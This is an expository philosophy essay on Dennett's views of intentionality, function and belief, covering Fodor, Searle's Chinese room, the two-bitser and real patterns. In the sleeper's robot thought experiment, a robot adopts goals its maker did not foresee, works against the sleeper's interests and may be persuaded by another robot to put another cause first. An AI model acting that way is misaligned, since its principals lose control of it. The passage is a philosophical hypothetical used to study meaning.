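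Dennett replied to Fodor again in *Fun and Games in Fantasyland* (2008), in the journal that had published *Against Darwinism*. According to Ventura's *Against Fodor*, Dennett and Godfrey-Smith both partly accepted Fodor's point about laws, and advised against explaining evolution by deducing each outcome from a general law. This concession does little to weaken Dennett's position. Fodor accepts that a woman may fall because she slipped on a banana peel, although there is no law about banana peels and falling. Sober asks why a claim about what one trait did for a population should then need a law about traits.

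The philosopher Jon Ringen had earlier tried to make Dennett choose between two views of nature's purposes. As Dennett reports the dilemma in his 1993 reply, he had to side either with neo-Darwinians, who reduce purposes to a mechanical process or get rid of them, or with an Aristotelian view that purposes are real and can't be reduced to anything else. (Ringen attributed the Aristotelian view to Bennett, whose position Dennett thought was subtler. Alex Rosenberg, an American philosopher of science, is an eliminativist who does deny that there are purposes in nature.)

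Dennett rejects both options. A system with purposes of the kind Ringen has in mind would respond appropriately to new circumstances on principle, not just most of the time. Dennett says there are no such systems, "human or otherwise". He compares them to a frictionless bearing, an ideal that real things approximate more or less well. Natural selection falls short of the ideal because it can only filter the variants that turn up, and nothing guarantees that a useful one will. Ringen thought that principles of optimality predict that snails castrated by parasites will evolve the best response. Dennett replies that they either will or won't, and if they don't, the parasites may drive both the snails and themselves extinct.

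Some engineers, too, are "doltish and habit-bound" and will adopt a good design if it occurs to them, but may well never think of it. Others are much cleverer. Dennett concludes that engineers and natural selection differ in degree, and that purposes are neither as illusory as Ringen's neo-Darwinians think nor as irreducible as his Aristotelian thinks.

It is a good answer to anyone who thinks that human designers always see what is needed, but a weaker defence of Mother Nature. Even a dull engineer can draw a bridge, see that it would collapse and throw the drawing away. Natural selection has no drawings to throw away and, as von Bülow notes, tries out "even the stupidest options" on living things. Dennett could reply that an engineer's foresight is built up from countless small trials and errors in her brain. But two things at opposite ends of a gradual series can still be very different,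 and an engineer, unlike natural selection, can be mistaken about a bridge that doesn't exist yet.

### Mother Nature has no use for beliefs

Von Bülow tests talk of natural selection's purposes by taking it seriously. If it makes sense to take the intentional stance toward natural selection, ascribing beliefs and desires to it should be useful. Desires are easy to ascribe. Mother Nature "wants" creatures that reproduce well, so in most places she "wants" them to see well. In dark caves she "wants" them to have small eyes or none, because eyes take a lot of resources to build and are useless there. One might then say that she "believes" that good eyesight helps animals survive in sunlight but not in caves.

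Mother Nature can "believe" that good eyesight helps only in the sense that animals with good eyesight survive longer, on average, than the rest. The belief would be false if those animals did better or worse by accident, for instance because lightning kept striking the ones that could see. That might happen to a few animals, but von Bülow thinks it is too unlikely to take seriously over many generations. We can therefore say that a trait spread because it helped, without appealing to Mother Nature's beliefs. We never have to say that she chose it because she mistakenly thought it would help.

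He somewhat overstates how reliable selection is, since chance can spread a slightly harmful gene to every member of a small population. But the gene spreads because its carriers happen to have more young, and saying that Mother Nature held a false belief about it adds nothing to this explanation.

A defender of the idiom might point instead to animals whose surroundings have changed. A frog in a laboratory snaps at pellets, as if it had outdated information about what small dark things are. Perhaps it does have false information, but then the mistake is in the frog, whose nervous system evolved in a world of flies, and not in natural selection. Selection in the laboratory would begin to favour frogs that ignored pellets.

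This matters because the possibility of false information distinguishes the intentional stance from other kinds of design stance. We needed that possibility to explain why a chess computer with a misplaced rook on its internal board made a bad move. Millikan also held that talk of nature's beliefs adds nothing, and von Bülow's test shows why, since there is nothing Mother Nature could have false information about.

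Von Bülow doesn't think the design stance fits natural selection either, since nobody and nothing designed it. One could say its function is to produce well-adapted organisms only in the sense that everything has the function of doing whatever it regularly does. He proposes a simpler "selection stance", between the physical and design stances. Someone who takes it treats a process as one that keeps favouring things with more of some quality, and expects that quality to increase. The quality might be reproductive success in animals, or skill at solving a problem in computer programs that engineers breed by copying and varying the best ones. He suggests the stance might also apply to the immune system, which produces antibodies at random and favours those that react to an infection.

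The selection stance can't explain by itself why a particular trait helps, so biologists also need the other stances. To explain the broken-wing display, a biologist has to say that a fox chases the bird because it takes the bird for easy prey. This ascribes a false belief to the fox, not to the bird, so the explanation isn't circular. This kind of explanation also doesn't require minds to have always existed, because earlier creatures could adapt to heat, salt or light, which have no beliefs.

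### What remains of Dennett's view?

Dennett could give up the figure of Mother Nature and keep most of its uses. A biologist could still come up with hypotheses by asking what a clever engineer would have wanted, and then test them, as with the bird that lays four eggs. The engineer does not have to exist for one of the hypotheses to be right.

Free-floating rationales do not need Mother Nature either. Von Bülow suspects that Dennett keeps her because he wants these reasons to be real and thinks that a real reason needs someone to appreciate it. But each step of the bird's rationale is a fact about cause and effect. For example, a predator is more likely to follow a bird that seems unable to fly. Von Bülow thinks it is enough that some possible creature could grasp such a pattern, even if none ever evolved. Even this may not be necessary, because the chicks would survive whether or not any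 creature could grasp the pattern.

Materialists explain design by selection and minds by design, and this account is easier to defend without talk of natural selection's purposes. With Sober's causal definition, a biologist can say that hearts are for pumping without ascribing a reason to anyone. Ratcliffe and Fodor can then no longer object that the explanation of minds already assumes a mind.

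Dennett would have to weaken his 1993 claim that biology and psychology use just one sort of explanation. Both fields start by assuming that a thing is well suited to its circumstances, and look for a special reason when it isn't. But psychologists also explain people's actions by their false beliefs, and the theory of natural selection has no equivalent. He could still say that the intentional stance is a subspecies of the design stance, but not that explanations by natural selection belong to that subspecies.

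He would also lose one reason for thinking that functions are indefinite because, as Millikan argued, a nature without beliefs has no rival interpretations. The more ordinary uncertainty of cases with several causes would remain. Von Bülow imagines a species in which good eyesight first helped animals avoid predators and later helped them choose mates. For a while, there may have been no single main reason why selection favoured it, or each benefit may have been half the reason.

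Dennett wrote in 1987 that human intentionality comes from that of natural selection, which he called "just as real". Yet in the same passage he described natural selection as "blind and unrepresenting". If it represents nothing, it has no meanings from which ours could derive. But much as it produced eyes without being able to see, it can still have produced brains that represent things.

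## Is the meaning of human thought derived, as a machine's is?

Dennett's remark that human meaning comes from natural selection is part of an argument about machines. Many philosophers think that a person's thoughts have meaning of their own, whereas a sentence, a map or a computer means only what people use it to mean. If so, a machine could converse as well as we do without having a thought about anything. According to Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, the standard reply is that a computer's meaning isn't derived from its programmers. Dennett instead accepts that it is, and argues that the meaning of human thoughts is derived too.

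### Searle's contrast

Dennett and Haugeland explain the contrast with the sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba". The marks on the page are about Napoleon because people who know of him use them to talk about him. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. A historian's belief that Napoleon went to Elba seems different, since it is about him without anyone having to read or use it. Its intentionality is original, which 1000-Word Philosophy (2014) explains as the result of a mind's natural activities.

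John Searle gave the contrast its best-known defence. Searle, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), imagines himself in a room with a supply of Chinese characters, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He finds the shapes in the book, copies out the shapes it prescribes in response, and passes them back. His answers might convince the people outside that someone in the room understands Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word. The characters mean something to the people outside, and following the rules doesn't make them mean anything to him. He concludes that a computer can't understand anything merely by running a program, since running a program is all he did. In people and animals, he thinks, intentionality is a product of causal features of the brain. (Searle died in September 2025, and Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?*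 (2025) uses the same thought experiment to contrast AI with human thought.)

Dennett and Haugeland describe how easily people extend the contrast from books to all machines. An encyclopedia contains information only because people made it for their own use. If someone loads it into a computer that answers typed questions, a naive user may think she is talking to a person, but the system is still a tool. A chess computer has goals, such as winning and concealing its plans, but people gave it those goals. Dennett and Haugeland find the generalization from such examples to any machine, however independent, persuasive but "not really an argument". A few simple machines can't show what a much more complicated one would be like.

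### A coin detector goes to Panama

Dennett's own argument appears in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988), an essay he had included in *The Intentional Stance* the year before, and more fully in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (Dennett, 1995). The argument begins with the drinks machine that accepts quarters and some slugs. Dennett calls its coin detector a "two-bitser", after the slang for a quarter, and uses Q for the physical state it enters when it accepts a coin. In its original setting, Q means roughly "here is a quarter", because the machine's makers and owners want it to detect quarters.

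Panama's quarter-balboa has its own design and lettering, but American mints made those of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, so vending machines can't distinguish the two. In the United States, a quarter-balboa is a slug. Suppose that the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chooses a used two-bitser to detect quarter-balboas. Its parts haven't changed, and the same coins still put it into the same physical state. But it is now correct when it accepts a quarter-balboa and mistaken when it accepts a US quarter.

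Dennett considers whether the device's past might delay the change, for example if nobody resets a counter that stood at 1,435,792 when the device left the United States. He thinks this makes no difference. If the franchise holder chose the device because it can detect quarter-balboas, it is correct the first time it accepts one. If it arrived in Panama by mistake, its first acceptance there means nothing, but later ones will mean "here is a quarter-balboa" once people rely on it for that. Nothing inside the device would distinguish it from one that the Panamanian government had ordered specially.

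Searle and Fodor can accept all this. They think the states of a drinks machine don't really mean anything, so it hardly matters what we say about them when the machine is moved. They disagree with Dennett only when he applies the same rules to people.

### Jones among the schmorses

To make the comparison with people, Dennett and Haugeland adapt a thought experiment by the American philosopher Hilary Putnam. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that it has schmorses instead of horses. Only a trained biologist with special equipment could tell the two animals apart. Somebody takes a man called Jones there without his knowledge. He looks out of the window, sees a schmorse and thinks he sees a horse.

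Believers in original intentionality hold that there is a fact about whether Jones is mistaken, even if nobody can discover it. They might say that his memories of horse shows and cowboy films tie his concept to the animals he knew on Earth, so he is wrong. Dennett replies that the answer depends on how Jones classified animals before he left. If he counted anything that looked like a horse as a horse, he is right, just as he would be right to call a table on Twin Earth a table. If he meant one biological species, he is wrong. If he had never considered the difference, there may be no answer.

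Dennett also tells a story, without vouching for its truth, about people in Siam who had a word for cats but had seen only Siamese ones. When they first saw another breed, they had to decide whether the word applied to it. Dennett doubts that there was a fact about whether the word meant "cat" or "Siamese cat" before the question came up.

Dennett argues persuasively that human concepts can leave cases open, but an indefinite meaning isn't necessarily derived. Jones's concept could be vague without being borrowed from anyone. The meanings also change for different reasons. The two-bitser's state came to mean something new because other people chose the device for a new purpose. If Jones's concept gradually comes to include schmorses, that will be because he rides them, feeds them and learns about them. His surroundings affect what he means, as they do for the two-bitser, but the change doesn't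 have to depend on anyone else's purpose.

### The sleeper's robot

Dennett needs a further argument to show that the meaning of our thoughts is derived, and he tells a story about a machine much more capable than a coin detector. Someone wants to be alive in 2401, and the only way is to lie frozen in a capsule until then. The capsule will need energy and protection for about four centuries, and the sleeper can't count on distant descendants to look after it. A fixed installation would be cheap, but it couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway there. So the sleeper has the capsule built into a giant robot that can find energy and avoid danger.

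Since the sleeper can't steer, the robot has to make its own plans. Other people have had the same idea, and their robots compete with this one for energy. Some are parasites that will exploit any robot they can, so the sleeper's robot has to judge quickly which ones to cooperate with. It will adopt goals that its builder couldn't foresee and may spend a century on a project that does the sleeper no good. Another robot might persuade it to put some other cause above the sleeper's survival.

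Now suppose, as Dennett's opponents do, that an artefact can have only derived intentionality. Then the sleeper is still the source of everything the robot's states mean, even when it is working against the sleeper's interests. Dennett calls this view "client centrism". To challenge it, he borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as survival machines for their genes. The argument runs roughly as follows:

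1. The robot exists to keep the sleeper alive, so its states have only derived meaning, whatever goals it acquires later.
2. Human beings exist because bodies like theirs helped genes to make copies of themselves.
3. People are therefore related to their genes as the robot is related to the sleeper.
4. So human thoughts, too, have only derived meaning, however far people's goals depart from copying genes.

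Dennett says of the genes, "They are the Unmeant Meaners, not us!" But he says that readers who dislike this conclusion can reject the first step and accept that a sufficiently sophisticated artefact could have real intentionality. He recommends this in 1995, and says that what the robot finds meaningful would be "exactly as real as the meaning you enjoy". He still regards our genes as the original source of our intentionality, although we can go beyond their interests, and he rules out treating people and the robot differently.

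Dennett (1994), in *Postscript, 1994*, was puzzled that philosophers had dismissed the idea of survival machines as too radical. He thought the biology was uncontroversial, because nobody disputes that bodies are produced by a process that tracks the "interests" of genes. The quotation marks matter. Biologists agree that genes spread when they help to build bodies that reproduce well, but biology doesn't commit them to the view that genes have interests in the way the sleeper has an interest in reaching 2401. The third step doesn't account for this difference, which is that the sleeper thought about the future and wanted to see it.

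Searle can also resist the comparison without discussing genes. In his view, the robot lacks original intentionality because its control system only runs a program, not because somebody built it for a purpose. The Chinese room is meant to show that running a program isn't enough for understanding. People have original intentionality because their brains have the right causal powers, and whether brains arose by selection, breeding or luck doesn't matter to him. Dennett thinks it is absurd to accept that the robot could manage its affairs as well as a person and still deny that it means anything. But this is a disagreement about what programs can do, and the comparison with genes doesn't settle it. Searle still has to say which causal powers matter and why no machine that runs a program has them.

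### Can meaning come from something that has none?

Foss (1994), in *On the evolution of intentionality as seen from the intentional stance*, accepts that evolution produced our capacity for meaningful thought but denies that this makes our meaning derived. Foss calls us the "Unmeant Meaners" and argues that we can't have borrowed our meaning from evolution, because evolution itself doesn't mean anything. If von Bülow is right that we don't need to attribute beliefs to natural selection, that supports Foss.

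The objection to derivation can also be put as a regress. The sleeper can give the robot a goal because the sleeper already has one. If the sleeper got that goal from someone else, that person must have had it first, and so on. The chain has to start with something whose goal wasn't derived. If it starts with genes, then genes have original intentionality, and Dennett has moved Searle's special property from people to molecules. But if genes have no intentionality either, people can't have derived theirs from them.

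A similar difficulty arises if thoughts get their meaning from other people's interpretations, since interpreting somebody means thinking about them. Rosenberg (2015) notes that such a theory immediately invites the charge of begging the question.

Dennett would say that the regress depends on looking for a point at which real meaning begins. He compares this to looking for the first mammal. Mammals emerged even though no animal was dramatically different from its parents, and meaning could likewise have developed by small steps from processes that had none. This is a good answer to someone who asks exactly when the first thought occurred. It doesn't explain how meaning could be derived from something without meaning, because on this account natural selection produced meaning but had none to pass on.

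One thing can help to explain another without having anything to pass on to it. Nanay gives the example of his shirt, which is white partly because he didn't drip coffee on it that morning, but nobody would say that its colour is derived from his avoiding the coffee.

Dennett and Haugeland use a shopping list to try to make it more plausible that the meaning of human thought is derived. The marks on a written list have derived intentionality. If the shopper remembers the items instead, they argue, whatever stores them in her brain has exactly the same status as the ink. They are partly right, because a pattern of brain activity wouldn't be about milk if it had no connection with her seeing, wanting and buying milk, just as the ink wouldn't be about milk if nobody could read it. But the purposes that give the memory its role are her own, so the comparison shows that a part of her brain owes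 its meaning to the life of the whole person, without showing that the person owes her meaning to anything else.

Dennett's position is stronger if he gives up the word "derived" and keeps the claim that natural selection produced meaning without having any itself. He can then agree with Foss that our thoughts don't get their meaning secondhand from evolution. He can also agree with Searle that people really mean things, while denying that meaning something requires a property no machine could have.

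### Nanay on traits and their types

Nanay raises a different objection to the argument. He thinks that natural selection, whether or not it means anything, can't explain what minds are for in the way that a programmer explains what a program is for.

One reason concerns what selection can explain. Suppose a mutation gives a sister a useful trait that her brother lacks. The brother dies, and the sister has a daughter who inherits the trait. According to Sober, whom Nanay cites, the daughter has the trait because her mother had the mutation and passed it on, and her uncle's death made no difference. Neander replies that selection does help to explain such traits when it is cumulative, with each round building on earlier ones. Nanay points out that Dennett doesn't need to explain each individual's traits, since he could say that selection explains why the human population has minds like ours.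 But Sober also claims that selection only eliminates and never creates, which would threaten that explanation too, and Nanay concludes that Dennett is relying on a disputed claim. A defender can give Sober and Cummins the same answer, that elimination affects what later mutations have to build on.

Nanay's main objection would apply even if selection does explain traits. He argues that if a computer's meaning is derived from its programmer, the programmer's work must be enough to explain what the computer is supposed to do. It need not explain what the computer actually does, which also depends on things like the power supply. A designer makes a corkscrew to open bottles, and that is enough to explain why opening bottles is its function. If a factory makes thousands from one design, each has the function because it is a corkscrew of that type.

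Natural selection works on a series of organisms. We explain why a woman's heart has the function of pumping blood by saying that selection favoured her ancestors' hearts for pumping it. This explains the function of her heart only if it is the same type of thing as theirs. Nanay therefore asks what makes something a heart, and considers three answers.

Many biologists and philosophers sort traits by function, so that a heart is anything whose function is to pump blood. This correctly counts a malformed heart as a heart, but it can't explain why the woman's heart has that function, which was the aim. We would have to know its function before we could count it as a heart, so the explanation would be circular.

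Defining a heart by its shape, size and structure would avoid the circle, but hearts vary too much in form. A fish's heart has one upper chamber, an amphibian's has two, and only crocodiles, birds and mammals have two fully separate lower chambers. Even within one species, a badly malformed heart may lack the usual structure. Defining a heart by what it actually does is no better, because a malformed heart may not pump.

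Nanay finds more promise in sorting organs into types by descent. Biologists call two traits homologous when they come from the same ancestral trait, and one could say, roughly, that two organs are of the same type if copies of the same genes produced them. Some philosophers of biology object that genes and surroundings shape an organ together, so we can't isolate the genes' contribution. Nanay thinks one could answer this objection by also requiring a shared path of development. The harder problem is that an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg are homologous, so sorting by descent would group them together even though they are different types of organ.

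Nanay argues that counting only recent ancestors brings the circle back. The eagle's eyes also go back to that amphibian, and Nanay thinks we would call both animals' eyes the same type of organ. The same amount of time has passed for the eyes as for the forelimbs, but selection went on favouring eyes for seeing, whereas it came to favour the eagle's forelimbs for something new. So what counts as "recent" depends on what selection favoured the trait for, which Nanay equates with the trait's function.

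This last step isn't justified, because a defender of selected-effect functions can describe what selection favoured without using the word "function". Among the eagle's more recent ancestors, birds whose forelimbs gave better lift left more young. Further back, animals left more young if their forelimbs carried them better over the ground. These are claims about cause and effect, and Sober's sorting toy showed that such claims don't require a purpose. The defender can trace a forelimb back through its ancestors to the point where the causes of success changed, and say that its function is whatever effect has favoured it since then, without first deciding whether to call it a wing.

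Sorting by descent then works better than Nanay allows. The wing and the foreleg can both be forelimbs, and forelimbs can have different functions at different times. Because a limb that helped an animal run may also have begun to help it glide, the boundary between the two functions will be vague, but that doesn't make the sorting circular.

The contrast with artefacts is also less sharp than it looks. A corkscrew that leaves the factory too bent to open a bottle is still a corkscrew, because workers copied it, badly, from a design that other corkscrews share. Similarly, a malformed heart is still a heart because it too is a poor copy. The two-bitser also casts doubt on the idea that designers determine an artefact's function. Its designers made it to detect quarters, but in Panama it detects quarter-balboas.

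Nanay's objection exposes a difference between programmers and natural selection. A programmer can stipulate that a certain number in a computer's memory stands for the position of a rook, but evolution involved no stipulation that a certain brain state stands for a horse. What Jones thinks when he looks out of the window depends on what he has learned. Here, as with beliefs about a neighbour, Dennett therefore needs an account of learning more than a better way of classifying hearts.

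### What follows for machines

If Dennett's argument succeeds, it removes one reason for denying that machines can think. Nobody could say that a machine's states have no real meaning just because somebody made it for a purpose, since the same would be true of us. But the argument wouldn't show that any existing machine thinks. The two-bitser, a coin detector, and the sleeper's robot are both artefacts. Dennett credits the robot with real meaning because it deals with the world in elaborate ways and can protect and control itself, abilities the two-bitser almost entirely lacks.

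A machine's meaning might still be worth having even if all of it were derived. Menary (2010) discusses Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who hold that only states with underived content count as cognitive. They concede that derived and underived content differ only in how a state comes to have content, not in kind. For example, a written word and a thought can both be about Paris. Menary asks whether, given this concession, the distinction matters to cognition at all.

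If the argument fails because people have original intentionality, machines might still be able to have it. The American philosopher Fred Dretske thought an artefact could acquire original intentionality, but not have it when first made. Dennett objected that Dretske was looking for a threshold where there is only gradual change, and that a machine might owe a useful structure to its engineers' knowledge instead of its own experience. But Dretske's view already allows the sleeper's robot to start with borrowed aims and end with its own. It leaves open whether present AI systems, which acquire many of their abilities in training, have done the same.

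We can argue more simply, and without ascribing purposes to genes, that having a maker doesn't rule out original meaning. Suppose we discovered that the hidden engineers who bred wild animals for reasons of their own had also bred our ancestors, perhaps for entertainment. This would be shocking, but it would be strange to conclude that nobody had ever really thought about horses, or that our thoughts had always been about entertaining the engineers. If our makers' purposes wouldn't take away our meaning, then an engineer's purpose doesn't by itself prevent a machine from having meaning of its own.

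Searle could accept this argument and still deny that the machine thinks, because his case rests on what programs lack, not on who wrote them. Nanay says his own criticism doesn't show that computers can't think, or even that their intentionality differs from ours. In his view, anyone who wants to argue that the two are similar has to study how computers work.

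## Are functions and beliefs real, or only useful descriptions?

If a coin detector's errors depend on what people use it for, perhaps a person's beliefs also depend on how someone chooses to describe her. Dennett's early writing encouraged this reading. In *Intentional Systems*, he says a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict it. He calls the decision to treat a chess computer as an intentional system "pragmatic", and says we find it convenient to treat the machine "as if" it had beliefs.

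Many critics concluded that beliefs, on this view, are useful fictions. Philosophers call this kind of position instrumentalism, which treats a theory as a tool for making predictions that can work even if the things it mentions don't exist. Navigators, for example, can find their position by supposing that the stars are fixed to a sphere that turns around the Earth. Dennett used the word "instrumentalism" himself for a time but, according to Stich in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*, later called this "a tactical error". Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote his 1987 sketch of an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, "there are no such things as beliefs", although in practice we can't do without talking about them.

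Beliefs are easy to fit into a physical world if they are useful fictions, but if nobody strictly believes anything, there is no intention left to reconcile with materialism. This view would differ from eliminativism only in holding that we should keep talking about beliefs. It would also leave unexplained why such talk succeeds. The sphere of stars is a useful fiction because the Earth really turns, and there should likewise be some fact about people that makes it useful to treat them as believers. Baker's dilemma about malfunction showed that functions raise the same question.

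In *True Believers*, Dennett tried to discourage the instrumentalist reading. He says people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective fact. Anyone can also adopt astrology as a strategy for predicting people, but there are no "astrological systems" because it doesn't work on anybody.

The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested a harder case. Suppose some Martians are such good physicists that they can predict the day's closing share prices from the motions of particles, without thinking of anyone as a believer. This raises the question of whether we are believers only to observers who can't do the physics. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a pattern. When a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict the exact motions of his fingers and vocal cords. But they would not see that countless other motions, by countless other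 people, would also have been orders for 500 shares and had the same effect on the market.

He also imagines a Martian and a human competing to predict what will happen after they overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone. She learns that the caller will be home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to bring wine. The human predicts that a car will stop in the driveway and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way. The human's success would look like magic to someone without the idea of belief.

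### How short can a description be?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gives a general account of what the Martians would miss. He had often compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are mathematically defined points, not physical parts of a thing. Critics disagreed about whether centres of gravity are real. Dennett adds the example of his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity but useless, so he needs a way to distinguish good abstractions from worthless ones.

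His main example is a set of six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed each row as alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, which makes five black bars, but it got some dots wrong at random. The bars are obvious in the picture with 1 per cent of its dots wrong, but nobody can see them in the one with half its dots wrong.

Someone who wants to send an exact copy can list the colour of each dot, which takes 900 bits (a bit is one yes-or-no choice), or send the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions. Dennett doesn't give totals, but we can estimate them. Suppose the rule and the number of wrong dots together take 50 bits. Identifying each wrong dot among the 900 takes 10 bits, since ten yes-or-no choices can distinguish 1,024 things. With nine wrong dots, the total is 50 + 90 = 140 bits.

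With 90 wrong dots, the same method takes 950 bits, which is more than the full list takes. In a better code, the sender and receiver agree on a numbering of every possible set of 90 wrong dots, and she sends only the number of the right set. That takes about 418 bits, for a total of roughly 470.

| Wrong dots | Rule plus an address for each | Rule plus one number for the whole set |
|---|---|---|
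| 9 (1%) | 140 bits | 120 bits |
| 90 (10%) | 950 bits | 470 bits |
| 225 (25%) | 2,300 bits | 775 bits |
| 297 (33%) | 3,020 bits | 870 bits |
| 450 (50%) | 4,550 bits | 945 bits |

According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The bars are therefore real at 25 per cent noise, even for someone who knows only the wasteful code. At 50 per cent the bars no longer shorten the description, so he denies that they are in the picture, although the same program produced it. He adds that naming a picture "F" does not count as a short description, because a system with a name for every possible picture of 900 dots would need names 900 bits long.

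The test doesn't depend on human eyesight. If someone converted the dots into a string of letters and digits, most people would see no pattern in it, but the data would be just as compressible. Creatures with other senses might notice patterns that we overlook.

### Patterns that permit prediction

Dennett also wants patterns to help predict what happens next. His example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells. Each cell is on or off and has eight neighbours. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, and a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on. All other cells go off or stay off.

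A glider is a shape made of five cells that are on. After four ticks, the same shape appears one cell lower and one cell to the right. Anyone who spots a glider on an otherwise empty grid can predict that after 4,000 ticks it will be 1,000 cells lower and 1,000 further right. Applying Conway's rule to every cell of a 2,000-by-2,000 grid would give the same answer but take 16 billion checks. The quick prediction works by treating the glider as one moving thing, although no cell moves. It can fail, for example if the glider runs into an "eater", a shape that destroys gliders and then repairs itself.

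Gliders and other shapes could in principle form a computer that runs any program, including one that plays chess. Dennett cites an estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about ten trillion cells. At a millimetre a cell, the screen would be three kilometres across, and it would look like a hazy glow from far enough away to see it all. But someone who knew which streams of gliders stood for which chess moves could predict the next stream by working out a good move.

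Ladyman points out in *Patterns All The Way Up* that the Game of Life is misleading in some ways. Its patterns appear in only one kind of data, the states of the cells. In science, a real thing usually shows up in several independent ways. Physicists became convinced that atoms exist when quite different methods of counting them gave matching results. Beliefs do better than gliders by this standard. A driver who believes a bridge is closed will say so if asked, take the long way round, and warn her friends.

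### What follows for beliefs and functions?

Dennett calls his position mild realism. He contrasts it with Fodor's view that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that match them, like sentences in an inner language. Dennett thinks people's behaviour can have a definite order even if no single process in the brain has the same structure.

He illustrates this with more pictures of bars. This time the program scatters black dots most thickly around five places in each row. It then repeatedly picks three dots in a column and turns all three the majority colour. Fairly sharp bars emerge, although the program has no instruction to draw an edge. Dennett thinks language similarly makes beliefs look more sharply defined than the processes behind them, because words are distinct.

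The eliminativist Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to find a pattern so much better than belief that scientists will abandon belief. Dennett accepts that this might happen, but says greater accuracy alone wouldn't be a good enough reason to abandon it. For example, we can easily predict that a man will duck if someone throws a brick at him, whereas tracing the light and nerve signals would be hopelessly complicated. Richard Rorty held that the pattern is only in the eye of the beholder. Dennett replies that no one has become rich by betting on astrological patterns, although people have by selling them.

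The argument from patterns supports the reality of functions less well than that of beliefs. Hearts that pump form an excellent pattern, and doctors rely on it. But by this standard a leaking valve is only an exception, like a white dot in a black bar. To call the leak a failure, we need something like a history of selection. That history doesn't depend on anyone's predictions, so functions have a better claim to reality than the pattern alone would give them. A false belief, by contrast, is part of the pattern. If a driver wrongly believes that a bridge is closed, her belief still helps us predict her route.

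### Brown and Jones interpret Ella

Two people can find different real patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines that Jones bets on a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown bets on a complicated pattern and expects few. Both get rich, and Jones may do as well as Brown because he can place more bets.

Now suppose that Brown and Jones each have a full account of what Ella believes and wants. To use invented numbers, each makes a prediction about her in 100 cases. They agree and are right in 80, agree and are wrong in 6, and disagree in 14, of which each gets 7 right. Both therefore get 87 right. If nothing shows in advance who will be right when they disagree, neither can improve by learning from the other. Dennett thinks there may then be no deeper fact about which account describes Ella's real beliefs.

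The American philosopher Donald Davidson also accepted that two interpretations can differ without either being wrong, but he compared them to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which are different scales for the same temperatures. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the difference, because rival interpretations can lead to different predictions. For example, Brown might predict that Ella will kill herself and Jones that she won't. Even if she does, Jones can count his wrong prediction as one of the errors he always expected. Dennett admits that a close look at her last moments would favour Brown, but says that looking so closely means giving up the intentional stance for a more detailed one.

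Two interpretations can each be useful overall, but they can't both be right where they contradict each other. Dennett would do better to say that Ella has the beliefs on which all the best interpretations agree, and that the rest is unsettled. Those beliefs could still be real, just as a hill is real even though it has no exact starting point. Dennett comes close to this view in *True Believers*, where he says that it can be an objective fact that two interpretations are equally good. He also says there that radical disagreement between good interpretations is "practically negligible" for human beings, but that is hard to say of a disagreement over suicide. His claim about Ella also depends on how brains work. If Fodor is right, one of her brain states might settle what she intended.

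### Bennett's question about chemistry

Bennett sides with Dennett, but he thinks Dennett makes ascribing beliefs look too easy. Chemical explanations of an animal's behaviour are deeper and more precise than explanations by belief, so using beliefs needs a justification. Dennett sometimes writes as if it needs none, and sometimes as if we use beliefs only because we don't know the chemistry. Bennett gives a better reason, which is that explanations by belief can bring together events that have nothing else relevant in common. He says Dennett has explained this point well without making proper use of it.

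Bennett's unity condition says that we should explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only when they unify cases that have no one stimulus or movement in common. Thermostats fail this test. So does a sea animal that waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, because a single trigger explains every case and talk of belief adds nothing. Another animal runs after food, swims to it, climbs to it or kills it, depending on what it smells or hears. These episodes belong together because each time the animal was in a situation where it could get food, or in one that seemed similar, and did something likely to get food in such a situation.

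The condition also helps us decide which beliefs an animal has, in cases like Fodor's frog. Suppose an animal sometimes snaps at fly-sized bits of bark. Dennett would appeal to natural selection to call this a mistake, but Bennett would look at what else the animal does. If it also catches flies in other ways, and ignores bark when it does so, we have reason to say it took the bark for a fly.

Bennett suggests that Dennett should stop talking about stances, because the word makes him sound less of a realist than he is. Dennett replies that one theorist's unifying concept is another's "inflationary shorthand for a mere disjunction of tropisms", meaning that a sceptic can always replace "it wants food" with a list of automatic responses. He says we can always settle for the physical stance "in principle", and use the intentional stance when we find it illuminating. He accepts Bennett's account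 of the food-seeking animal, but thinks it follows from his own rules, which are to assume that the animal is rational and to ascribe no more thought than the evidence requires.

The sceptic's list has a weakness that Dennett could have pressed. Suppose the animal, faced with an unfamiliar clue, digs up some food. The list needs another entry, while "it wants food and thinks it can get it this way" needs no change. The more varied the behaviour, the more the explanation by belief shortens the description, so Bennett's condition is close to the test in *Real Patterns*. Dennett is right that this is a matter of degree, but it still gives a reason for ascribing beliefs to some animals and not to thermostats. (Whether those beliefs cause anything is a separate question.)

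### Does a pattern need an observer?

Dennett says that patterns have a "loose but unbreakable link to observers", because a pattern is by definition something that could be recognised. If only a mind can recognise a pattern, a materialist can't explain minds by patterns without assuming a mind at the start. According to Danny Reviews, William Seager's essay in a collection on Dennett defends an empiricism "that takes mind or 'patterns' as basic". A materialist can't accept this view if it means that minds are basic.

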